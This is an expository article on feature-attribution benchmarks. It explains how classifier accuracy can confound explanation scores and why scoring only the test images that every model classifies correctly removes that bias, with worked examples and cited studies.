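# Classifier accuracy as a confounder in explanation benchmarks, and restricting the test to samples every model gets right

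## How explanations are scored against known features

An explanation benchmark tests methods that explain the predictions of machine learning models. Its designers build a dataset in which they know which parts of every input carry information about the right answer. They train a model on it, run an explanation method on the model, and measure how closely the parts the method highlights match the informative ones. Researchers use the scores to rank explanation methods and to test whether one kind of model yields better explanations than another.

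Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. The most probable class is its prediction, and the probability it assigns to that class is its confidence. An explainer, which much of the literature calls a feature attribution method, takes the classifier and one input and returns an importance score for every feature of that input: every pixel of an image, word of a text or edge of a graph. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe a common recipe. Alter a group of features $S_j$, run the classifier again, and take the change in its output as the importance of the group:

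$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the intact input and $x \setminus S_j$ is the altered input. Other explainers use the classifier's internals to compute how steeply its output changes with each pixel.

For an image, the importance scores form a heat map, which is bright where importance is high. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows a set of heat maps for one slice of a brain scan containing four artificial lesions with irregular outlines. The classifier had to tell whether the lesions in a slice were regular or irregular. White contours mark the lesions, so a perfect heat map would be bright inside the four contours and dark everywhere else. Most of the heat maps highlight most of the lesions, but generally not all. For some classifiers, the explainer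 Deconvolution covered the brain with a regular grid of bright pixels, which looks like an artefact. A lesion left dark is harder to interpret, because the explainer may have missed it or the classifier may not have used it.

### Planting the informative features

There is no known ground truth for which pixels matter to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) gave this as the reason feature attribution is so hard to evaluate quantitatively, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

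Oliveira and colleagues deliberately avoided having experts mark the important regions by hand. A classifier may pick up a pattern that no expert knows about, and an explainer that correctly shows the pattern would then lose points. Experts may also mark a useless region, for instance because of a chance correlation in a small earlier study, and an explainer would then lose points for not highlighting it. Medical opinion also changes. For example, researchers are now challenging the long-held assumption that amyloid and tau plaques play a causal role in dementia.

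Benchmark designers plant the features that carry information about the label, and these features make up an input's ground-truth mask. An explanation score measures how well a heat map agrees with that mask.

### Two datasets: Tetris shapes and artificial lesions

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images of 64 by 64 pixels from tetrominoes, the four-block shapes of the game Tetris. They used the T and the L. Each block measures 8 by 8 pixels, so a shape covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels before a slight blur widens its edges. Apart from some rescaling, an image is a weighted sum

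$$x = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\eta$$

of a shape pattern $a$ and a background $\eta$, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how clearly the shape stands out. The background is either pure noise, noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a grey-scale photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each dataset has 40,000 images.

In the linear task, an image with a T near the top left corner has label 0 and an image with an L near the bottom right corner has label 1. Each image contains only one shape, but the mask always covers both places. Clark and colleagues reason that the empty spot where the L would be is as informative as the T. A classifier could therefore, in principle, solve the task from one corner, which is half of the mask.

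The XOR task, which takes its name from the logical operation "exclusive or", closes that route. Both shapes appear in every image, and each one either raises or lowers the pixel values beneath it. If both raise them or both lower them, the label is 0. If one raises and the other lowers them, the label is 1. The four combinations are equally frequent, so someone who knows only the sign of the T is left with even odds on the label. No pixel of the T carries any information by itself. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that interactions between variables can create information that none of them has alone. (XAI-TRIS has two more tasks, one that multiplies shape and background and one that moves and rotates the shapes.)

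Oliveira and colleagues wanted a test closer to medical practice. They took brain slices from 1,007 healthy adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-scan collection, and converted them to 270 by 270 pixels. To make lesions, they blurred random noise, converted it to black and white, and kept the connected white patches as candidates. They then sorted the patches by compactness, which is the patch's area $A$ divided by the area of a circle with the same perimeter $p$. This ratio equals $4\pi A/p^2$, which is 1 for a circle and about 0.79 for a square. Regular lesions have a compactness above 0.8, and irregular ones have a compactness below 0.4.

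Each slice received three to five non-overlapping lesions at random places in the brain, either all regular (round) or all irregular (ragged), and this type is the slice's label. The mask shows the same lesions on a black image, so it differs from slice to slice. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that become common in ageing brains, but the distinction between regular and irregular has no medical meaning. Oliveira and colleagues chose it because classifying slices as healthy or lesioned, the natural question for a doctor, would have left no obvious mask for the healthy class. Since all lesions in a slice share one type, a classifier could label the slice correctly from a single lesion.

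### Three explanation scores

The heat map with all importance scores made positive is $s$, the mask is $F$, and the number of features in the mask is $n$.

Top-n precision takes the $n$ features with the highest scores and counts the share that lies in the mask:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_n(s) \cap F|}{n}$$

Only the ranking matters. A feature that barely makes the top $n$ counts as much as the brightest one.

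Mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

The earth mover's distance score also takes into account how far off the mark the importance lies. Picture the heat map as a heap of sand with total mass 1, and the mask as the same mass spread evenly over its features. The transport cost $\mathrm{OT}(s,F)$ is the least work, mass times distance, that turns the one into the other. With $\delta_{max}$ for the longest distance between two pixels of the image,

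$$\text{EMD score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s,F)}{\delta_{max}}$$

All three have a perfect score of 1. An example with a row of eleven pixels shows how they differ. Let the mask be pixels 1 to 4, so that $n = 4$ and the longest distance is 10.

| Heat map | Top-n precision | Mass accuracy | EMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 0.45 on pixels 1 and 2, 0.05 on pixels 10 and 11 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
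| Broad: 0.20 on each of pixels 1 to 4, 0.10 on pixels 5 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The narrow map scores higher on mass accuracy, and the broad map scores higher on the other two measures. If the classifier really used only pixels 1 and 2, the narrow map would be nearly correct, yet its top-n precision is only 0.5. Moving its stray 0.10 onto pixels 1 and 2 would make the map exactly right. Mass accuracy would then rise to 1, but the EMD score would reach only 0.90, because half of the mass would still have to move to pixels 3 and 4. Top-n precision would be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on which of the zero pixels filled the two remaining ranks.

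Clark and colleagues recognized this problem and added mass accuracy to their other scores because a classifier might use only a subset of the mask, which they write "must be considered equally correct". But a heat map with all its importance on one pixel of the mask gets a perfect mass accuracy of 1, whichever pixels the classifier used.

As a baseline, random importance scores have an expected top-n precision equal to the mask's share of the image, which is a little over an eighth in the linear task. Their mass accuracy is about the same. On the EMD score, random heat maps averaged about 0.875 in the XAI-TRIS tasks with fixed shapes, so a score of 0.86 on those tasks is no better than random.

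The names of these metrics, and whether higher or lower is better, vary between papers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which describes a benchmark built on questions about pictures of simple objects, uses the name "relevance rank accuracy" for top-n precision and "relevance mass accuracy" for mass accuracy. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report the transport cost itself and the share of importance outside the mask, so lower is better for both.

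### Correct about the data, or correct about the model

All three scores rest on the assumption that the mask is the correct explanation. Whether it is depends on what an explanation should mark. On a data-centred view, it should mark features statistically related to the label, while on a model-centred view it should mark the features this particular classifier relied on for this prediction, called its decision features. Most authors use "faithfulness" in the model-centred sense, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

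Shapley values divide a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The interventional version gives credit only to features that the model's formula contains, while the observational version also gives credit to features that merely correlate with those. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between them depends on the use, and they test one case for each.

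Chen and colleagues used a bank's loan decisions for the model-centred case, since a rejected applicant wants to know what would change the output of the bank's actual model. They trained a model to predict defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their features to the average, one at a time, in order of importance. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one. For the data-centred case, they simulated a search for genes behind a drug response, with 40 causal genes among 1,000. A biologist doing this search cares about the causal genes, not the particular model trained. The observational ranking recovered more of these genes because the model had picked only a few from each correlated group, and the observational ranking also gave credit to the others.

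Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want an explanation to show what drives a model's prediction, even if that is a spurious correlation. This makes sense when the purpose is to catch a classifier relying on irrelevant features. If it recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, the heat map should highlight the watermark.

The strongest reasons on the other side come from suppressor variables. A suppressor is a feature that has no relation to the label and still helps a model, by cancelling noise in other features. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two features,

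$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where $s$ is the signal to be predicted and $d$ is a disturbance independent of it. The model $x_1 - x_2$, with weights 1 and −1, recovers $s$ exactly. With $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Set $x_2$ to zero and the output jumps to 4. By the model-centred test $x_2$ matters a great deal, and an explainer that reads off the size of the weights gives both features equal importance. Yet $x_2$ contains nothing about $s$. A data-centred mask would include only $x_1$, and this explanation would have a mass accuracy of 0.5.

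Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted will probably conclude, wrongly, that age is a risk factor. A company could make the same mistake if it finds a protected attribute such as sex highlighted in its hiring model, since the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from the other features. *Feature salience* (2026) raises the same concern about watermarks. A classifier may use a watermark only to cancel noise, and attributions alone are not enough to distinguish this harmless use from a real shortcut.

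Haufe and colleagues therefore ask for the statistical association property, under which any feature that an explainer gives significant importance must be statistically associated with the label. They regard this as necessary for most uses of explanations, from checking models to finding targets for treatment. They also object that "using a feature" is hard to define. In a two-feature example much like the one above, a real change in the disturbance changes both features together and leaves the output unchanged. The output changes only if one feature is artificially altered alone. Deletion tests of faithfulness make this artificial kind of change, so they give higher scores to explainers that highlight suppressors.

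The property would rule out every pixel in the XOR task if it were applied to one pixel at a time. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are tied to the label by construction.

Chen and colleagues are probably right that neither view is better in general. But a benchmark has to choose one standard, and the usual one mixes the two by comparing a mask from the data with a heat map from a model. The two views give the same result only if the classifier uses the whole mask and nothing else. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), who propose a public benchmarking platform in *EXACT*, state as a requirement that the model should ideally learn only the planted patterns, but they concede that in practice models also use suppressors. *ShapBPT* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a classifier that recognises an object from only some of its details. High accuracy rules out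 neither problem, because even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the rule that produced the labels, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each explainer twice, once on the true function behind the data and once on models fitted to noisy samples. Every error in the first run comes from the explainer, but the second run mixes the explainer's errors with the model's.

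### When the classifiers differ

Most benchmarks have only the second kind of run, and many compare several classifiers, some of which differ in their pre-training. Pre-training means first training a model on another task or dataset, usually one with plenty of examples. Fine-tuning then adapts some or all of the model's layers to the task of interest. This practice is common in medicine, where labelled images are scarce. Two classifiers with different pre-training may make similar predictions using different features.

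A confounder is a third factor that varies with the thing under study and independently affects the result. If one hospital has more deaths than another but also admits sicker patients, severity of illness is a confounder, and the raw death rates can't be used to compare quality of care. Classification accuracy can be a confounder in an explanation benchmark. Oliveira and colleagues compared classifiers with different pre-training, found that explanation scores rose with accuracy, and named accuracy as a possible confounder. When the more accurate classifier also gets the better heat maps, the cause may be its pre-training, its accuracy, or a closer match between its decision features and the mask.

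XAI-TRIS and the MRI study both use a common remedy for differences in classifier accuracy, which is to score only the test images that every compared classifier gets right. It is unclear how much of the difference between classifiers this removes, and whether what remains could still be mistaken for a difference in explanation quality.

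## Why a weak classifier can make a good explainer look bad

A heat map depends on the explainer, the image and the classifier's decision features, but the explanation score compares it only with the mask. If the decision features differ from the mask, a heat map that shows them exactly can still lose points.

Suppose a slice from the MRI dataset has four lesions of 100 pixels each, so its mask has 400 pixels. A strong (accurate) classifier uses all four lesions, and a weak one uses only one. A perfect explainer gives equal importance to every pixel the classifier used and none to the rest.

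For the strong classifier, the 400 highest-scored pixels are the mask, so top-n precision is 1.0. For the weak classifier, only 100 pixels have any importance, and the other 300 in the top 400 come from pixels tied at zero. If ties are broken at random, about one of those 300 will land in another lesion, because the slice has 72,900 pixels. Top-n precision is then 101/400, or about 0.25. In general, if a classifier uses only pixels inside the mask, a perfect explainer's top-n precision is roughly the share of the mask that the classifier uses.

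Mass accuracy is 1.0 for both classifiers, since no importance lies outside the mask. The EMD score falls in between. If the other three lesions are each 100 pixels away from the one the weak classifier uses, three quarters of the mass must travel 100 pixels. The longest distance in the slice is about 380 pixels, so the score is about 0.80.

A top-n precision of 0.25 could also come from a bad explainer on the strong classifier:

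| What the classifier uses | What the explainer marks | Top-n precision | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four lesions | Exactly that | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One lesion | Exactly that | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All four lesions | One lesion | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| All four lesions | 100 lesion pixels and 300 others | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 lesion pixels and 300 others | Exactly that | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One lesion | All four lesions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

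A perfect explainer on the one-lesion classifier produces the same heat map as an explainer that misses three of the strong classifier's lesions, so any score calculated from the heat map and the mask alone must be the same for both. Both get a perfect mass accuracy score, but as the fifth row shows, this metric penalizes a faithful explainer when the classifier uses evidence outside the mask.

In the last row of the table, an explainer that marks every lesion regardless of the classifier gets a perfect score, although three quarters of what it marks had no influence on the prediction. Clark and colleagues found something similar in practice when they included a Laplace filter as a baseline. The filter is a simple edge detector that does not use the classifier, yet on smooth noise backgrounds it outperformed nearly all the explainers in both the XOR task and the task with moving and rotating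 shapes.

Clark and colleagues concede that top-n precision and the EMD score "do not fully achieve invariance" to how much of the mask a model uses. They put top-n precision in the appendix and prefer the EMD score partly because it penalizes omissions less. In their comparison of hypothetical heat maps, one that covered part of the shapes scored better than one that traced their outlines.

This leniency has limits. In the linear task, the two shapes are near opposite corners, well over a quarter of the image's diagonal apart. If a classifier uses only one corner, half the mass of a faithful heat map would have to be moved that far, so the map would score below random heat maps, which get about 0.875.

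### Planted motifs that a network only partly uses

The same problem is well documented for graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network classifies a graph, or single nodes in it, by repeatedly updating each node's state from the states of its neighbours. To build a benchmark, designers generate a random graph and attach a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the label. The motif is the ground-truth mask, and an explainer scores well if it picks out the motif's nodes or edges. Tortorella (2025) still describes datasets with annotated ground truth as the typical starting point for evaluating graph explainers.

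A popular motif is the house, a square with a triangular roof, which has six edges because the two shapes share one. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, point out that the square or the triangle alone can also give the correct prediction. A perfect explainer marks three of the six edges if the network relies on the triangle, for a top-n precision of about 0.5, and four if it relies on the square, for about 0.67. In either case, the network may be classifying every sample correctly.

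Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) listed such pitfalls in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and Chaszczewicz (2023) summarizes them in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* The house is an example of redundant evidence. If part of a motif is enough for a correct output, we shouldn't expect an explainer to find all of it. Poor training is a separate problem, because an explainer that fails to find the motif may be correctly describing a network that never learned it.

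Even a well-trained network's architecture may be misaligned with the mask, for example because it forces the network to process parts of the graph outside the motif. No explainer could then isolate the motif without misrepresenting the network. A network can also learn one class as a default. It looks for motif B and, if it finds none, returns the class that goes with motif A, without using motif A at all.

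(Faber and colleagues also warn about trivial explanations, where something as simple as marking a node's nearest neighbours matches the mask. This inflates scores, much like the edge detector did.)

Testing an explainer on a network that may use only part of a motif requires another way to see what the network uses. In *DT+GNN* (2022), Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, including Faber and Wattenhofer, build graph networks that people can read directly. Each node is always in one of at most ten states, and small decision trees determine how its state changes. After training the network in the ordinary way, they replace its internal calculations with these trees and prune the branches that don't help accuracy.

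On one benchmark, BA-2Motifs, every graph contains either a house or a cycle. The readable network classified all test graphs correctly, as did an ordinary graph network. Its final rule counts the nodes recognised as part of a house and outputs "house" if there are at least five, and "cycle" otherwise. The network does not learn to recognise cycles. When Müller and colleagues derived importance scores from the trees, the scores highlighted the whole house in a graph with a house, but only one node of the cycle in a graph with a cycle. Scored against the motifs, the explanations would look good for one class and bad for the other, even though the network's accuracy is 100%.

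In the Tree-Cycles benchmark, the network has to find the nodes that belong to cycles attached to a branching tree. Apart from the root of the tree, only cycle nodes have exactly two neighbours. The readable network finds the nodes with two neighbours, then the nodes next to those. It decides after two updates, before information from the far side of the cycle has reached the node it is classifying. Its accuracy is again 100%, even though it can't be using the whole cycle, which is the mask.

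These findings come from a special kind of network, and an ordinary network with the same accuracy might use more of the motif. But they prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate while using only a fraction of the mask, so sparse decision features are not evidence of a weak model.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, make the complementary point that a weak network may use "an entirely different rationale" from the planted one. For redundant evidence, they propose accepting several masks. If $P$ is the set of features that the explainer marks and $\zeta$ is a list of valid masks, the score is the best match in the list:

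$$\text{score} = \max_{F \in \zeta} \frac{|P \cap F|}{|P \cup F|}$$

For example, a network may recognise a molecule as mutagenic from a carbon ring with an NH₂ or NO₂ group, and an explanation that shows either structure should get the full score.

This works well if the alternatives are few and a network uses only one of them. In the slice with four lesions, the list would have to include all 15 combinations of one or more lesions. A faithful explanation of the one-lesion classifier would then score 1, but an explanation that missed three of the strong classifier's four lesions would also score 1, so we still couldn't tell the two cases apart by their scores.

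Evidence about the classifier would separate them. One test in the graph benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) provides some. It starts from nodes that the network gets wrong, plants extra edges called decoys, retrains the network, and scores explanations only for nodes that the network now gets right. The changed prediction is good evidence that the network uses at least some of the decoys, but weaker evidence that it uses all of them, so an explainer could still lose points for correctly leaving some out.

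### The same explainer with a different classifier

In a similar dispute in medical imaging, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps for chest X-rays with masks that radiologists drew by hand. They found that the heat maps often missed the marked disease and concluded that doctors shouldn't rely on such heat maps to interpret a model. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, objected that the classifiers might be at fault. A faithful heat map won't show where the disease is if the classifier doesn't locate it.

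To show how much the classifier matters, Baniecki and colleagues changed the classifier and kept the explainer, Grad-CAM, fixed. Grad-CAM derives a heat map from a late layer of an image network. They trained a network to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays, then fine-tuned it in two opposite ways. One version got an extra reward for heat maps that matched the radiologists' mask, and the other for heat maps that avoided it. They measured predictive performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. They measured agreement with the mask by the hit rate, the share of images in which the brightest point of the heat map is inside the mask.

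| Condition | Fine-tuning | AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Heat map drawn into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Heat map pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened region around the heart) | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Heat map drawn into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Heat map pushed out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

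For the second condition, two networks with the same AUC have hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00. Anyone who tested Grad-CAM on only one of them would conclude that it is excellent or useless, depending on which one they chose. Baniecki and colleagues infer that such a test measures the combination of model and explainer, and primarily the model.

I would put the second half of that more cautiously.

The extra reward applied to the heat map itself, so the fine-tuning may have changed what Grad-CAM displays more than what the network uses. Baniecki and colleagues adapted the procedure from earlier work on fooling explainers in this way. Their result shows that the score can change enormously while predictive performance stays the same, but not that the features the network uses changed along with the heat maps.

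Their larger experiment also produced more modest effects. They combined three network architectures with four other explainers and fine-tuned two versions of each pair on 668 images, one with its explanations drawn into the mask and the other with them pushed out. On 234 other images, the mass accuracy of the two versions mostly differed by less than 0.1. The largest gap was 0.17, for a vision transformer without pre-training, explained with SmoothGrad, which averages the results for many noisy copies of an image. Its two versions had AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723, so comparing their predictive performance would not have revealed the difference.

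### The data-centred reply

Someone with a data-centred view can reply that the score is right. Clark and colleagues argue that users often expect explanations to show features that are truly related to the label, whether or not they say so. A doctor looking for signs of disease gets little help from a heat map that faithfully shows a classifier relying on unrelated features.

This reply works well for importance outside the mask. If the 300 other pixels in the fifth row of the lesion table are suppressors, a mass accuracy of 0.25 is a fair score for the explainer on the data-centred view.

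The reply is much weaker when the explainer omits informative features. The statistical association property limits which features an explainer may highlight, but doesn't require it to highlight all the informative ones. The heat map that highlights one lesion out of four satisfies the property, but its top-n precision is only 0.25. So even a strict defender of the data-centred view has reason to prefer mass accuracy when classifiers may use different amounts of the mask.

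If several explainers run on one classifier, a data-centred benchmark can rank them by how well they point to informative features, but this ranking does not measure faithfulness. If one explainer runs on several classifiers, the differences in score come partly from the classifiers on either view. A claim that one classifier is "better explained" than another therefore needs some account of which features each classifier uses.

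### Do weaker classifiers use fewer features?

The example of the four lesions assumed that the weak classifier uses less of the mask. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a slice has three lesions, and a classifier judges each one correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others. If it uses one lesion, it is right with probability $q$. If it goes by the majority of all three, it is right with probability

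$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

With $q = 0.8$, the accuracy is 80% for one lesion and 89.6% for three. Using more of the mask makes the classifier better.

But classifiers also differ in how accurately they judge each lesion. A classifier that judges only one lesion, with 95% accuracy, beats one that judges three with 65% accuracy each, which is right only about 72% of the time. If the lesions are equally large, a perfect explainer has a top-n precision of about 0.33 on the better classifier and 1.0 on the worse one, so the bias is reversed and the better classifier makes the explainer look worse.

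The largest relevant comparison points in this second direction. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) asked how few pixels 15 image classifiers need to keep their predictions. The classifiers, three from each of five families, differed in size and pre-training, and all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Kelly and colleagues drew 500 labelled images at random, plus another 500 without labels.

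They used ReX, which divides an image into four pieces, blanks out different combinations of them, and runs the classifier on each altered image. It subdivides the pieces that were enough to produce the original prediction and tests again. After 20 rounds with different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the prediction, then adds them to a blank image in that order until the classifier returns its original class. The result is an approximately minimal sufficient pixel set, because finding the true minimum would take far too much computation. The set has to reproduce the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, so misclassified images have one too.

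The sizes below are averages over the labelled images, as a percentage of the image.

| Model | Accuracy | All images | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 80.0% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 27.1% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 81.4% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 26.5% |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% |
| ResNet152-D | 82.8% | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| ResNet152-B A1 | 82.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% | 16.6% |
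| ResNet152-B A2 | 84.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 18.7% |
| ViT Huge V2 | 87.2% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 88.2% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ConvNext-V2 Large | 88.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 89.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v2 | 89.4% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| EVA-02 Large V1 | 89.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| EVA-02 Large V2 | 89.4% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
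| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

More accurate models tend to need fewer pixels. Inception V3, the least accurate, needs 23.9% of the image, and EVA Giant, which has over a billion parameters, needs 5.4%. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the pixel set is about −0.85.

That correlation comes mainly from differences between the families. Accuracy varies by four percentage points among the three Inception models, but Kelly and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of their pixel sets. Inception V4 is almost exactly as accurate as ResNet152-B A2 but needs 60% more pixels. ViT Large is the most accurate model and needs about twice as many pixels as the smallest ConvNext set. ViT Huge V1 is more accurate than all the ResNets and needs more pixels than any of them. Architecture and pre-training probably matter more here than accuracy,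 but five families are too few to separate the three effects.

Within each model, misclassified images tend to have larger sets. Kelly and colleagues estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between classifiers, since their accuracies vary by as much as ten percentage points. Misclassified images needed an additional 2.6% of the image area (standard error 0.4%), and an additional 3.3% on Caltech-256, a small second dataset. These effects are small compared with the differences between classifiers. On correctly classified images alone, Inception V3 still needs 23.1% of the image and EVA Giant 5.2%, so the gap between them hardly changes.

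The pixel sets also differ in location. Kelly and colleagues took the most accurate model from each family and compared their sets on images that all five classified correctly. They measured the overlap of two sets $A$ and $B$ by the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. The average overlaps ranged from 0.14, between EVA Giant and Inception V4, to 0.30, between the ConvNext model and ViT Large.

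The difference in size explains part of this. Going by the average sizes, if EVA Giant's set always lay within Inception V4's much larger one, their Dice coefficient would still be only about 0.38. If the two sets were placed at random, it would be about 0.08. The actual figure of 0.14 is closer to chance than to complete containment. On a picture of a seashell, the ResNet model's set was in a different part of the image from all the others. However, an image can contain several sufficient sets, and ReX was configured to report only the one with the highest responsibility. Two classifiers whose reported sets don't overlap might therefore both be able to classify the image from either set.

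### Enough pixels and used pixels

Kelly and colleagues measured which pixels are enough for a prediction, but a classifier may use more pixels than that. For example, two classifiers for the lesion slices could both add a point for every irregular lesion, subtract a point for every regular one, and count a blanked-out lesion as zero. The lenient classifier outputs "irregular" if the total is above 0, and the strict one if it is above 2. Both are always right because each slice has three to five lesions, all of the same type.

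On a slice with four irregular lesions, both classifiers use all four in the same way, but the lenient classifier needs only one lesion and the strict one needs three. Their minimal sufficient sets would have 100 and 300 pixels, although their decision features are the same. The small pixel sets of the most accurate ImageNet models might therefore mean that these models rely on very little of the image, or that they gather evidence from the whole object and can still recognise it when most of it is gone.

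The way ReX blanks out pixels makes this harder to resolve. It sets them to zero after preprocessing, which doesn't necessarily make them black. Nearly every altered image is then unlike anything in the training data. A classifier that performs badly on such images will need more of the original pixels to produce its original answer, even if it doesn't use most of them in an intact photograph. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the size of the set may indicate how robust a model is to blanked-out images. They add that other fill-in values or blurring might affect the models differently. The Inception models could have larger sets than EVA and ConvNext because they are less robust to blanking, even if the models don't differ in what they normally use.

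ImageNet also has no planted mask, so the study can't show how a top-n precision would have changed, but it does make it harder to assume that a weaker model has sparser decision features. Clark and colleagues give a further reason for caution, using data with masks. They present their task with moving shapes as an example of models with similar classification performance but vastly different explanation scores. On smooth noise backgrounds, their fully connected network had 99.5% accuracy and their convolutional network, which is better suited to patterns that move, had 100%. The two networks' explanation scores differed more on mass accuracy than on EMD. Using less of the mask would not lower mass accuracy, so sparser decision features can't be the whole explanation. The explanations for one of the networks must have placed more importance outside the mask, either because the network used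 those pixels or because the explainers wrongly highlighted them.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task and the metric. When every lesion is hard to judge, the better classifier will tend to combine several, and its explanations will score higher on top-n precision. If one clear feature is enough to classify the image, the better classifier may rely on fewer features, and the weaker classifier's explanations will score higher. Mass accuracy doesn't depend on how many features a classifier uses, but it will be lower for whichever classifier relies more on the background. In the MRI study, explanation scores rose with classifier accuracy, which is consistent with several of these mechanisms.

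Planted data can help show which one applies, because the designers can generate the same slice again with fewer lesions. The change in the classifier's output shows how much it relied on the missing lesion. A slice with four lesions instead of five is still an ordinary slice, so unfamiliar images are much less of a problem than with blanked-out pixels. But removing lesions one at a time is not quite enough. Chaszczewicz, citing Faber and colleagues, reports that if either of two motifs is sufficient for a class, removing one changes nothing, so a motif that the network uses looks irrelevant. The designers would also have to remove lesions in combination, for every classifier they compare.

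## Scoring only the samples every model gets right

Removing lesions in every combination, for every classifier, is a lot of work, and it requires a dataset whose designers can regenerate each image. A cheaper remedy leaves the classifiers alone and changes which images count. Only the images that every compared model classifies correctly enter the score. They form the jointly correct set

$$J = \{x : f_1(x) = f_2(x) = \dots = f_m(x) = y\}$$

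where $f_i(x)$ is the class that model $i$ predicts for image $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the models to compare, and drop any that fall below a minimum accuracy.
2. Run the remaining models on the same test images and record which predictions are right.
3. Keep an image only if all the models got it right.
4. Run the explainer on each model for each of these images, and score the heat maps against the masks.
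5. Average the scores for each model, or compare the models image by image, which makes small differences easier to detect.

A benchmark could instead score all test images, including those the models get wrong. Or it could score each model on its own-correct set, the images that model gets right whether or not the other models do. The choice can affect which model scores highest.

### A worked example

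Suppose model A is 95% accurate and model B is 80% accurate on 1,000 images. Their explanation scores depend on who got the image right:

| | Images | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 780 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only A right | 170 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Only B right | 20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Neither right | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Images that only one model gets right tend to be harder, so even the successful model scores only 0.55 on them. Heat maps for wrong predictions score 0.30. The two models are treated identically here, and yet their averages differ under two of the three procedures:

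| Images scored | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.655 | 0.617 |
| Own-correct sets (950 for A, 800 for B) | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| Jointly correct set (780) | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Over all images, A leads by almost 0.04. The whole lead comes from the 190 images that exactly one model gets right. A is ahead by 0.25 on 170 of them and behind by 0.25 on the other 20.

The order reverses on the own-correct sets, although B's heat maps are the same as before. Hard images that the other model missed make up 18% of A's set but only 2.5% of B's. A's average is lowered because A classified more of the hard images correctly, while B's average excludes the ones it misclassified.

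Scoring only the images that both models classify correctly removes both sources of difference. It leaves out explanations of wrong predictions, which the weaker model has more of, and it tests both models on the same images. Scoring all images keeps the explanations of wrong predictions, and scoring each model on the images it gets right lets the images differ between models.

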